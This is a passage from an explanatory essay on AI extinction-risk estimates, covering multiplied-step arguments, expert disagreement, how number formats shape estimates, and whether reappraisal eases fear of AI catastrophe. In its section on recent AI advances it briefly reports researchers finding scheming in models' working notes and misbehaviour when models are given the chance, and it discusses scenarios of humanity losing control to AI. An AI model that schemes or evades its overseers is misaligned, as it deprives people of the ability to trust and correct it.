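because the failures share a cause. Once one thing has gone wrong, the people in charge are probably careless, so the next failure has an 82% chance, not 50%.

Nate Soares applied this criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He pointed out that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with an estimate near 1 in 2*ⁿ*. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares feared that the 5% estimate was a product of the number of steps.

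Carlsmith's figures don't quite support this. An appendix to his report has a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. But this is weak evidence, because he had tried to make the versions agree. Soares's own estimates differed more, at 77% from the three steps and 69% from the six, and he took the gap as a sign that he had fallen into the trap himself.

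In a reply printed alongside the comments, Carlsmith answered that some predictions do need many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should multiply the probabilities. He thought the skill was in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. Even the simplest case for doom seemed to him to have at least two parts, since somebody has to build the AI and then everyone has to die as a result.

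Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about particular steps, which is more useful than disagreeing about the method. Soares doubted that many AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. If he is right, the fourth claim nearly guarantees the fifth. Raising Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth claim to 80% would double his result to about 10%. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and was already thinking of raising the figure.

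One can also frame the argument so that survival requires a long chain of steps. Soares gave an example in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival, though he didn't endorse these figures. Carlsmith objected that humanity might not need all three, since it could surely survive some of the futures in which it had less time. Yudkowsky's point about forgotten routes therefore also applies to routes that lead to safety.

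Multiplying the probabilities is right, then, when every step is necessary and each probability takes the earlier steps as given. A person can test whether a step is necessary by asking whether they would be much less afraid if it turned out to be false. Carlsmith said he would be, for his own premises. To test a probability, they can imagine reading in the news that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that humanity would lose control after a trillion-dollar attack by AI can imagine reading about such an attack and ask whether 40% still seems right.

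Someone who wants to be calm may be tempted to keep adding steps. If they divide a claim they believe at 65% into two halves and give each half 65%, their credence in the whole claim drops to 42%, although they have learned nothing. Yudkowsky warned that a "motivated skeptic" would do this. He also singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he would love it to work, and that friends had mostly convinced him it might until he multiplied the steps. The method had led him away from the conclusion he hoped for, and he wanted to see more examples of its use before anyone called it a fallacy.

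In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, Van Gelder (2016) discusses the opposite error, in which people fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events. He suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain it. In everyday life, success at one stage is usually a good sign for the next, so people may treat unconnected locks as though opening one made the others easier to open.

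A similar error can exaggerate risks that have many possible causes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that if a disaster could happen in any of several ways, and someone slightly overestimates each, the sum can be far too high. Ten routes to catastrophe with a 1% chance each add up to 10%, but a person who gives each one a modest-feeling 4% will arrive at 40%. The post adds that people rarely write this sum down. They call the case for doom "disjunctive", meaning that things could go wrong in many ways, and leave the listener to imagine the total.

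The dispute continues. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and gave five reasons why things might turn out well. We might never build superintelligence (10%), ordinary training might make it safe (70%), better methods might (70%), people might shut it down after a near miss (60%), or it might be unable to defeat humanity (20%). The chance that all five fail is

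0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the reviewer had made all three mistakes even though he knew about them. The reviewer had said he was assuming that the earlier safeguards had failed, but he had also appealed to general uncertainty at each step. Harms showed that the same reasoning can also produce a high estimate of extinction. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds cautious, they imply a 63% chance that humanity dies out within the century.

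Harms also listed routes that the five stages leave out, such as people using an obedient AI to commit an atrocity. The reviewer had considered this elsewhere and put it at 8%. If he meant a disaster of the same size, his total estimate would be about 10%, and the 2.6% from the five stages would leave out most of it.

### Unease about very high estimates

People who multiply the probabilities correctly may still distrust the argument's concepts or how they came to hear the argument. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Nuño Sempere tried to explain why estimates such as 80% by 2070 made him uneasy. He belonged to a forecasting group called Samotsvety and had spent several years around people who held such views.

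Sempere's first worry is that chains of reasoning fail when their concepts are imprecise. He compares the case for doom with the case for funding government entirely through a land tax. In theory such a tax distorts nothing, because nobody can make more or less land, and many people find the reasoning flawless. But someone has to measure what the land would be worth without the buildings on it, a difficulty the theory leaves out. Words like "intelligence", "goal" and "power" may hide similar difficulties. Sempere had also learned many of the arguments from people imagining machines quite different from today's, and he wasn't sure which of the old concerns still applied.

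Sempere also distrusts reasoning from extreme cases. He accepts that an arbitrarily intelligent system would be very dangerous, and that systems will eventually approach that point if AI keeps improving. But he doesn't think it follows that the danger will arrive as soon as AI passes human level. Milder versions of it may come first and give people time to adapt.

Sempere also worries about which arguments people get to hear. When people who find the case for doom weak choose other careers, as in the invented example of the 1,000 students, their objections leave with them. A small and clever community has spent years improving the arguments for danger, and Sempere knew of no community that had put as much work into the arguments against. One of his fellow forecasters compared this to religion, where full-time defenders of Christianity greatly outnumber full-time opponents and so have a prepared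 answer to every common objection. The same forecaster admitted that defenders of evolution also have prepared answers, and they are right. So when a newcomer loses every argument with a specialist, that is weaker evidence for the specialist's view than it seems, though it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

Finally, Sempere suspected social pressure. He noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to become more worried. He had taken part in a rationality camp for young people and came to think that isolating people from their ordinary lives makes them more receptive to strange ideas, true or false. An instructor told him that the camp had since tried to correct this. His experience is a reason to give less weight to estimates people formed in such settings, though it is only one person's and he didn't expect it to generalise.

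A commenter on the post who thinks the risk is very high answered several of these points. They argued that an uneven search for arguments matters less once a debate is old, because the thousandth new argument seldom changes much. They also argued that weak AI today is a reason to expect more time, but not safety. Finally, they thought that society at large pushed people harder towards dismissing the danger than the Bay Area pushed them towards believing in it. This last point was more convincing in 2023 than after September 2026, when most Americans said in a Public First poll that they saw at least a moderate risk.

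Sempere thought an estimate of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes was "probably just incorrect", but his own estimate was still about 10%. A frightened person who goes from 10% to 1% after reading him has gone well beyond his conclusion. He openly gave weight to the feeling of unease behind his doubts, and he knew that putting a feeling into words can become a way of rationalising it. A person with a strong feeling of dread could equally give weight to that dread.

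### When the argument itself may be wrong

Like Lewis, Sempere keeps an inside view apart from an all-things-considered estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for getting from one to the other. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument about it is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the probability of *X* is the sum of two parts:

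P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

where the upright bar means "given".

Suppose someone has read an argument that puts the chance of doom at 80%. She thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as not, and that if it fails the chance is 5%. Her estimate should be

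0.80 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 42.5%

Her brother has read an argument that AI is safe, which puts the chance at 0.1%. He trusts it at 90%, and thinks that if it is wrong the chance of doom is 20%. His estimate should be

0.001 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 2.1%

Allowing for doubt nearly halves her estimate and makes his 21 times as high. Almost all of his new estimate comes from the possibility that his reassuring argument is wrong.

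Doubt about an argument therefore pulls an estimate towards whatever the person would believe without the argument, which need not be zero. If she had started with Carlsmith's 5%, given his reasoning a 50% chance of being right, and put the risk at 15% if it was wrong, doubting him would have raised her estimate to 10%. People who say that the future is too uncertain for anyone to believe in doom often assume, without noticing, that the chance of doom is zero if the argument for it fails.

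A long chain of argument can weaken a reassuring estimate as well as an alarming one. Ord and colleagues devised the formula for calculations that seemed to prove something safe. Before a particle collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, far greater than the risk they had calculated. After the collider had been running for five years, other researchers found a flaw. The physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to observe its destruction. The corrected estimate was even lower, so their conclusion was still true despite the flaw.

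The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that few people would know what figure to use for the collider. A frightened person might borrow a broad group's estimate, but it helps more to find a second argument that rests on different grounds, because then the person has to rely on a guess only if both arguments fail. Five articles that all say AI will be easy to switch off don't provide a second argument, because they rest on the same grounds.

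*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) disagrees with those who conclude that such rough figures are useless. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA of a possible disaster before its last launch in 1986, also without large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that when doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to use rough and contested probabilities because they have nothing better. It also considers the worry that, if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by threatening a big enough disaster, and responds that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny.

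### Refusing to be argued into things

Many people can't supply any of these numbers, because they can't tell whether the argument is sound. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a policy for them in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019). He recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander then read other cranks, who were just as convincing and contradicted one another, and concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history. He decided to believe the professors, even when an argument against their view makes complete sense to him.

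His justification is Bayesian. If false arguments in some field sound exactly as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument has a Bayes factor of 1 and should change nothing. But refusing to update at all is justified only if the factor is exactly 1. Suppose a listener would find 90% of true arguments convincing and 60% of false ones. The factor is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and a convincing argument for doom should raise their estimate from 5% to about 7%. That is much smaller than the jump to 60% or 80% that a gripping book can produce.

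Harms comes close to this, though he is very pessimistic himself. He thinks that a non-expert who finishes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as pessimistic as its authors has probably made an error, because no single book on a wild and controversial topic should make anyone extremely confident. The newcomers who raised their estimates after an hour with Soares at Harvard could take that as permission to lower them part of the way.

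The policy offers a frightened person relief, because they can admit that they can't refute an argument and still not accept its conclusion. One difficulty is that the policy must also apply to reassuring arguments. Someone who ignores Yudkowsky because they can't assess his arguments, but then adopts the view of a soothing podcast they can't assess either, is choosing by comfort. Another difficulty is that AI experts disagree with one another, whereas Alexander could fall back on professors of archaeology who broadly agreed. A frightened person who follows the policy therefore still has to decide whom to trust.

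Learned helplessness about arguments also has a downside for society, as Alexander acknowledges. People who never learn it are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. If everyone had followed this policy in 2005, hardly anyone would have looked into the dangers of advanced AI. He therefore calls it a "safety valve", and he still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. An ordinary worried reader can use it without much harm to anyone, but a minister deciding whether to regulate AI companies can't, because the minister has to act on somebody's argument.

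### Which doubts have AI's recent advances weakened?

Some of these doubts are about what AI will be able to do, and the advances of 2025 and 2026 bear on them. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that nobody would be able to build the systems he had in mind by 2070, and a further 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build them, because planning might not be very useful. The first doubt is now much weaker, as forecasters expect AI to complete a full day's software work reliably within a few years. The second has largely gone, because companies now compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.

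Removing both doubts altogether has a limited effect on his result. If the first two claims were certain, the other four would still give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%

which is about double his original figure. Everything above that has to come from a darker view of whether people can make such systems safe, or stop them if they aren't. Faster progress may well justify a darker view, since it leaves less time to prepare, but that is a separate argument and a person should make it separately. Sempere gave a 40% chance to the arrival of such systems by 2070, alongside his 10% for doom. If nearly all of his doom came from them, he was implying a chance of about 25% once they exist, and someone who shares his other opinions but now expects the systems to arrive should be closer to 25% than to 10%.

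Sempere also listed old concerns that he thought might not apply to near-future AI, including self-improvement and skilful deception. Self-improvement is harder to leave out now that AI companies use their own models to write code and to help with research on the next ones. On deception, Harms says researchers already find a good deal of scheming when they read models' working notes, and a good deal of misbehaviour when they give models the chance. He also says he wouldn't trust the models even if the tests found nothing, which makes him a poor guide to what good results would mean but doesn't discredit the bad results already found.

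Sempere's doubt about forecasting across decades is also weaker now, at least for people who think the decisive period is only a few years away. His suspicion that AI might become impressive without transforming everything has held up better. In 2023 he imagined people adapting to advanced AI as they had adapted to electricity and the internet, and three years later most people still found it only modestly useful. Advances in AI can't settle his other worries, which are about how a community selects its arguments and its members. Someone whose estimate was 80% mainly because of the people around them still has the same reason to lower it.

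## Is it better to think in one number, a range or words?

Carlsmith and Sempere both hedged their estimates heavily but still gave a percentage. Other people think it is a mistake to give one. That view appeals to people who lie awake over an estimate of 20%, because they can replace it with "somewhere between 1% and 30%" or "a real but moderate risk" without having to win an argument about AI. Doing so may make their thinking more or less accurate, and it may not reduce their fear.

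### The case against a single p(doom)

The most common complaint is that people don't know what each other's numbers refer to. They have different outcomes and deadlines in mind, and *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that some people mean the chance that everyone dies shortly after superintelligence arrives, assuming that it does.

That assumption can hide a great deal. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 25% chance that companies will soon build superintelligence, a 60% chance of doom if they do and a 4% chance if they don't. Her neighbour thinks they are 90% likely to build it, with a 20% chance of doom if they do and none otherwise. Their overall estimates are the same:

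- hers: 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 18%
- his: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0 = 18%

If both learned that a company was about to succeed, her estimate would jump to 60% and his would creep up to 20%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom), though many people assume he popularised it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his complaints, including that people with the same number may have wildly different pictures of how AI works. He also thinks that most people lack the calibration training to give a meaningful figure, and that the number has become something like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. One commenter couldn't tell whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 10%, to 1% or to nothing, so it is hard to keep probabilities out of his question too.

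Vagueness is the easiest of these faults to fix, because anyone can state the outcome, the deadline and the conditions, as survey designers already do. Grace and colleagues gave one group of researchers a version of their extinction question with a 100-year deadline. The mean answer was 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, compared with 16.2% for the version without a deadline.

But a clear definition doesn't provide evidence. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that AI has neither comparable past cases nor a theory reliable enough to replace them. Forecasters therefore have only their judgement, they say,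 and the results are "feelings dressed up as numbers". The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers estimating the risk from the deaths AI has caused so far. This would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but only for current AI, not for the future systems people fear.

The 2022 forecasting tournament gives this argument some support. Its organiser, Ezra Karger, told 80,000 Hours that experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability, 0.004%, to extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids. Both groups could consult a long record of past events for that estimate. They had no such record for extinction from AI, to which the experts gave 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%, an eightfold difference.

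A forecaster's record on other questions is little help in judging their estimates of very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Telling which is better with 95% confidence would take something like a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. So we can't tell from a good record whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million. A larger error, such as repeatedly saying 30% about events that happen 1% of the time, would be obvious after a couple of dozen forecasts, but nobody can run either test on extinction.

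Geoffrey Hinton has made much the same complaint. He has called the numbers wild guesses and, Axios reports, told CNN that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling". He has nonetheless given his own estimate of 10–20%.

Decimal places make the problem worse. The forum writer who averaged his own view with the superforecasters' called his post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, but averaging the log-odds would have given him 4.9%, so even the first digit depended on an arbitrary choice of method. Katja Grace arrived at 19% after a long calculation, but told her audience not to listen to it very much because she might change it the next day. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* also quotes the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who declined to give an interviewer any figure because he wasn't confident in his answer and thought that the habit of asking for quick estimates makes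 them seem more important than they are.

### Can anyone manage without a number?

None of this makes the risk small. In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that being unable to estimate a danger does not protect people from it. His view is useful here because he was not especially worried about extinction and thought very capable machines were still far off.

The objection about unique events is also weaker than it looks. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it counts as one of a kind depends on what one compares it with. They describe ways of improving forecasts of one-off political events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts can be good. But they think extinction from AI is much further from anything in the historical record than a country leaving the euro, and they are surely right.

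They have trouble avoiding rough probabilities themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic. That puts their own threshold for optimism near 0.015%. They also advise governments not to restrict AI development because restrictions would probably increase the risk. That claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented technology, with no better record of past cases to support it.

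Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is about legitimacy. A democratic government that imposes burdensome restrictions owes people a justification they can examine, which a hunch doesn't provide. But a person deciding whether to change careers or have a child doesn't owe the public that justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that forecasts may help private decision makers. Someone who cites their argument as a reason to stop thinking about the probability in private goes further than they do.

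Governments can't avoid weighing the danger either, because spending nothing on it is also a decision. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner who cares about human welfare and has a realistic dislike of risk. This planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low chance of extinction. The result depends on their assumptions about how much extra wealth is worth, but it shows that an estimate can fall a long way before the danger stops mattering to policy.

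A rough number can also show people where they disagree. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking employees of AI companies for their estimates. If somebody says 80%, the conversation can go straight to what a person in that job ought to do. The writer is too quick to assume that somebody who says less than 1% probably doesn't know the arguments. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew them well and still gave 0.12%.

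### What a range of 1% to 30% says

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends ranges for most people, and they look like a sensible compromise, but a range such as "between 1% and 30%" can mean several things. It may describe how far experts disagree, or how much a person expects their own opinion to change if they think for longer. It may also mean that the evidence doesn't single out any one probability, so the person's belief is best represented by the whole set of probabilities from 1% to 30%. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence.

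Someone with an imprecise credence can compare two choices at every probability in their range. If one choice is better at all of them, they should take it. If the better choice changes within the range, they can't decide from the range alone. The philosopher Adam Elga objected that imprecise credences therefore give poor guidance for action. For example, suppose a woman's credence that AI will cause a serious accident next year runs from 1% to 30%, and a friend offers her two bets, one after the other.

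| | If there is an accident | If there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | wins £90 | loses £10 |
| Bet B | loses £80 | wins £15 |
| Both bets | wins £10 | wins £5 |

At 1%, bet A loses her £9 on average, and at 30% it gains her £20. Her range of 1% to 30% therefore doesn't settle whether to take it, and she may turn it down. Bet B gains her about £14 on average at 1% and loses her £13.50 at 30%, so she may turn that down too. But taking both bets would have guaranteed her a profit of at least £5. Someone with a single credence wouldn't refuse both, because bet A is worth taking above 10% and bet B below about 16%.

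A defender of imprecise credences can answer that she should have considered the two bets together, or that she needs an extra rule for cases where the range doesn't settle the choice. One cautious rule is to judge every option by the probability in the range that makes it look worst. For someone deciding how seriously to take AI, this would often mean acting as though the risk were 30%, which a person who adopts a range for comfort is unlikely to want.

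In practice the objection often doesn't matter. Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus quotes, suggests starting with the decision and asking at what probability it would change. If a person would do the same thing at 10% as at 90%, and every plausible estimate lies between the two, they have no reason to look for a better estimate. Suppose someone's range is 1% to 30%. If they would stop paying into a pension only if doom were more likely than not, they can keep paying. But if they would leave their job to work on AI safety at anything above 10%, the range doesn't settle the decision, and they have to think harder about which part of it they believe.

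The range of 1% to 30% excludes zero and near-certainty, which is useful to someone who has been swinging between the two, but it doesn't show which part is most likely. Its midpoint is 15.5%, while averaging the log-odds of its ends gives about 6%. A frightened person will tend to notice the 30% and a hopeful person the 1%, and both figures are within the range.

Wide uncertainty can also tempt people to concentrate on the likeliest level of risk. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% but preferred to say that the risk was more likely than not below 3%, because "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. They can be misleading as descriptions, but a person's credence still has to be a mean. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. Their credence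 in doom should be

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 50% = 5.9%

They can accurately say they believe the risk is very probably only 1%. But this reassuring statement leaves out the unlikely case in which the risk is much higher, which accounts for most of the 5.9%.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

An alternative is to separate the evidence for doom, the evidence against it and what nobody knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the method with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is known to have a star, and Lohn calls this fraction the Belief in a star. Four sides in six either have a star or could have one, and this fraction is its Plausibility. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability of a star at one in three.

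Applied to AI, the method shows that experts with the same p(doom) can differ greatly in how much they think they know. One expert might feel fully informed and assign 0.25 to doom, 0.75 to safety and nothing to ignorance. Another might assign 0.001 to doom, 0.003 to safety and 0.996 to ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability of 25% for both, because he divides the evidence for doom by all the evidence and leaves out the ignorance. If the second expert instead divided the ignorance equally between doom and safety, the probability would be 49.9%.

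The method also gives erratic answers when people use it to combine opinions. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign it to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2%. He acknowledges that the techniques can produce strange results and that experts would be guessing these quantities too. His two practical questions are still worth anybody asking: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

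A range may not be calming, though. The expert who knows almost nothing has a Belief in catastrophe of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn expects that such high plausibility figures could push governments into stronger action. A person who gave up a p(doom) of 25% in order to worry less would probably not be reassured by a Plausibility of 99.7%.

### Why a smaller number may not feel smaller

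Fear isn't proportional to probability. The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful electric shock, and asked others about a chance of losing money. People would pay far more to avoid losing money when the loss was almost certain than when it was very unlikely. The likelihood made much less difference for the shock, because people reacted strongly even to a small chance of it.

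Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for the extreme case in which people who feel strongly about a bad outcome focus on it and hardly consider its likelihood. In a broader explanation called "risk as feelings", George Loewenstein and colleagues argued that people's emotional reactions to a risk can differ from their own judgement of it, because emotions depend heavily on how vividly people imagine the outcome. For example, a nervous flyer can fully believe the accident statistics and still be afraid.

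If fear of AI works in the same way, a person who cuts their estimate from 20% to 5% may feel almost as frightened as before, even though they now think catastrophe is only a quarter as likely. They can imagine their children dying just as clearly at 5% as at 20%. This is an inference from other risks, since the experiments involved a brief shock rather than a global catastrophe. It is also most plausible for changes in the middle of the scale. Someone whose estimate falls from 80% to a fraction of 1%, or who comes to think doom impossible, might well feel less afraid.

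Insensitivity to probability can also leave people too calm. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would reject it, because the word "nuclear" makes them think of bombs and meltdowns, whereas AI mostly makes them think of a handy tool. Wiggins writes about investment and offers no data, but his explanation fits the poll in which a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI likely and still left AI off their list of important issues.

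### How the format changes the answer

The best evidence on formats that directly concerns AI is the "1 in X" experiment that Grace described, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Members of the same sample later answered in the "1 in X" format, after seeing ten examples that ranged from a coin toss (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median estimates were then 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause.

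The figure for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000. The format and the examples changed together, so we can't tell which caused the drop. Several examples were of very rare events, which may have lowered the answers, and the percentage scale may have raised the earlier ones. Either way, most of these people can't have had a settled p(doom) in mind when they answered. Experts have usually thought about the question before, so their answers might shift much less, but the institute tried the new format only on the public. Karger's summary was that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

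Rewriting an estimate as "1 in X" may not make a frightened person feel better, because frequencies often sound worse than percentages when people are given a figure rather than asked to produce one, as they were in the survey. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis (2023)* reports that people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", and "5 in every 100" as riskier still, though all three are equal. These findings come from other risks, such as the side effects of a treatment. The paper recommends giving the same figure in more than one format, and a frightened person can do this with their own estimate. If 5% seems tolerable to them but 1 in 20 seems dreadful, some of their feeling comes from the wording.

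In research on risk communication that wasn't about AI, Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people who say "fifty-fifty" often mean that they have no idea, rather than a probability of 50%. Someone who puts the risk of doom at 50% can ask whether they would be surprised to learn that it was 5%. If they wouldn't be, their 50% probably means that they don't know, and it doesn't justify the fear that an estimate based on evidence might.

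Replacing numbers with words creates a different problem, because people interpret the same words in widely differing ways. David Budescu and his colleagues found this when they studied the verbal scales that climate scientists use, in which phrases such as "very likely" have official numerical meanings. Readers' interpretations were often far from those meanings, but improved when the numbers appeared next to the words. Khan's remark shows how badly a word can mislead people about AI risk. She used "optimistic" to describe a 15% chance of doom, which is higher than the figure that terrified so many people when Evan Hubinger gave it.

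Ranges don't reliably calm people either. Paul Han and his colleagues gave people hypothetical estimates of their risk of cancer, some as a single figure and some as a range, and found that a range could make them worry more. A patient may think a range means the doctors don't know what they are doing, or may focus on the upper end. Someone who already spends hours trying to work out the chance of AI doom could react the same way to being told it is between 1% and 30%.

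For someone who wants an accurate belief they can use, the best choice is probably a range with a stated outcome and deadline, plus a rough central figure for the few decisions that depend on one. For example, "Extinction from AI by 2100, somewhere between 1% and 10%, and I'd act on about 4%" is less precise than "17.42%" but much more informative than "moderate". Someone who replaces their 20% with "moderate" may find the word easier to live with, but if they would still make all the same choices, they have only changed how they describe their belief.

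## Does reappraisal work when the catastrophe could happen?

In psychology, reappraisal means changing an emotion by changing how one interprets the situation that causes it. Someone who lowers their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe to feel calmer is attempting reappraisal. Experiments show that reappraisal usually helps a little, but most of them used upsetting photographs that posed no danger to viewers. Extinction from AI might really happen, and that changes which parts of the method a frightened person can use.

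### Gross's model of emotion regulation

A frightening news story leads to fear in a way that fits the psychologist James Gross's standard account of how people manage emotions. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* explains that Gross describes an emotion as a sequence of situation, attention, appraisal and response. For example, a man's boss criticises him (situation), he notices the angry look in her eyes (attention), he thinks he is about to lose his job (appraisal), and he flushes and apologises (response).

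People can intervene at any point in the sequence. *Latent Structure and Profiles of Emotion Regulation* lists Gross's five families of strategies, which a person frightened by AI might use like this:

- situation selection: skipping a dinner where friends will talk about AI
- situation modification: going, but asking them to change the subject
- attentional deployment: concentrating on the food
- cognitive change: thinking differently about what the friends say
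- response modulation: breathing slowly, or hiding the alarm

Reappraisal belongs to the fourth family and has two common forms. Denny, Jungles and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking reappraisal*, illustrate them with a student who dreads an exam. She can reinterpret the exam by telling herself that she will probably do well and that the result won't decide her future. Or she can distance herself from it, viewing it as an impartial observer would, and see that exams are an ordinary part of any course.

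Stressing uncertainty, pointing to expert disagreement and looking for weak steps in the argument are all ways of reinterpreting the fear of AI catastrophe, because they calm people by making doom seem less likely. A person who takes a distant perspective might instead think, "I've read frightening news in a week when everyone was frightened, and my heart is pounding, as most people's would." They can think this without changing their p(doom).

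### How much reappraisal helps

In *Dealing with feeling*, Webb, Miles and Sheeran (2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of ways to regulate emotion. They measured effects in standard deviations (*d*), where a positive number means that people's emotions changed in the intended direction.

| What people did | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Took a different perspective | 0.45 |
| Reinterpreted the event | 0.36 |
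| Distracted themselves | 0.27 |
| Reinterpreted their own emotional response | 0.23 |
| Tried not to feel the emotion | −0.04 |
| Tried not to think about the event | −0.12 |
| Concentrated on the feeling or its causes | −0.26 |

An effect of 0.36 is modest. If we picked one person who had reinterpreted the event and one who hadn't, the first would be better off about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The benefit also varied by measure. According to the textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation*, strategies that change how people think had an effect of 0.45 on reported feelings and 0.55 on behaviour, but no significant effect on physiological measures, so a person can feel calmer while their heart still races.

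The gap between 0.45 and 0.36 isn't large enough to show that distancing works better. Denny and colleagues compared the two forms across 32 brain-imaging studies with 1,063 healthy adults and found that both improved people's feelings, with no significant difference. Distancing did more consistently reduce activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. They also cite an earlier training study in which only the people who practised distancing came to feel less stressed in general. So a frightened person probably loses nothing by choosing distancing, which leaves their estimate unchanged and avoids the risk of persuading themselves of a false one.

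Almost all the participants in those 32 studies were looking at unpleasant pictures. The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists test reappraisal on a danger that was still going on. In *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions*, Wang, Goldenberg and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions to a control group or to one of two kinds of reappraisal, interpreting the situation differently or looking for something good in it. Both kinds worked about equally well. They reduced negative feelings about photographs of the pandemic by 0.39 standard deviations, but negative feelings about the pandemic itself by only 0.24, or about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Wang told PsyPost (*Massive study provides evidence that a cognitive technique can help people*, 2021) that the team had measured only the immediate effects, so nobody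 knows how long the relief lasted.

These averages also include many failed attempts. In a review of reappraisal's drawbacks, Ford and Troy (2019) report that in some laboratory studies, between a third and a half of participants felt worse after trying it than when they responded naturally. In a diary study, nearly half of those who tried it on the most stressful event of their day rated their success below the scale's midpoint. Reappraisal works less well against intense stress, and some situations have few features that anyone could see differently.

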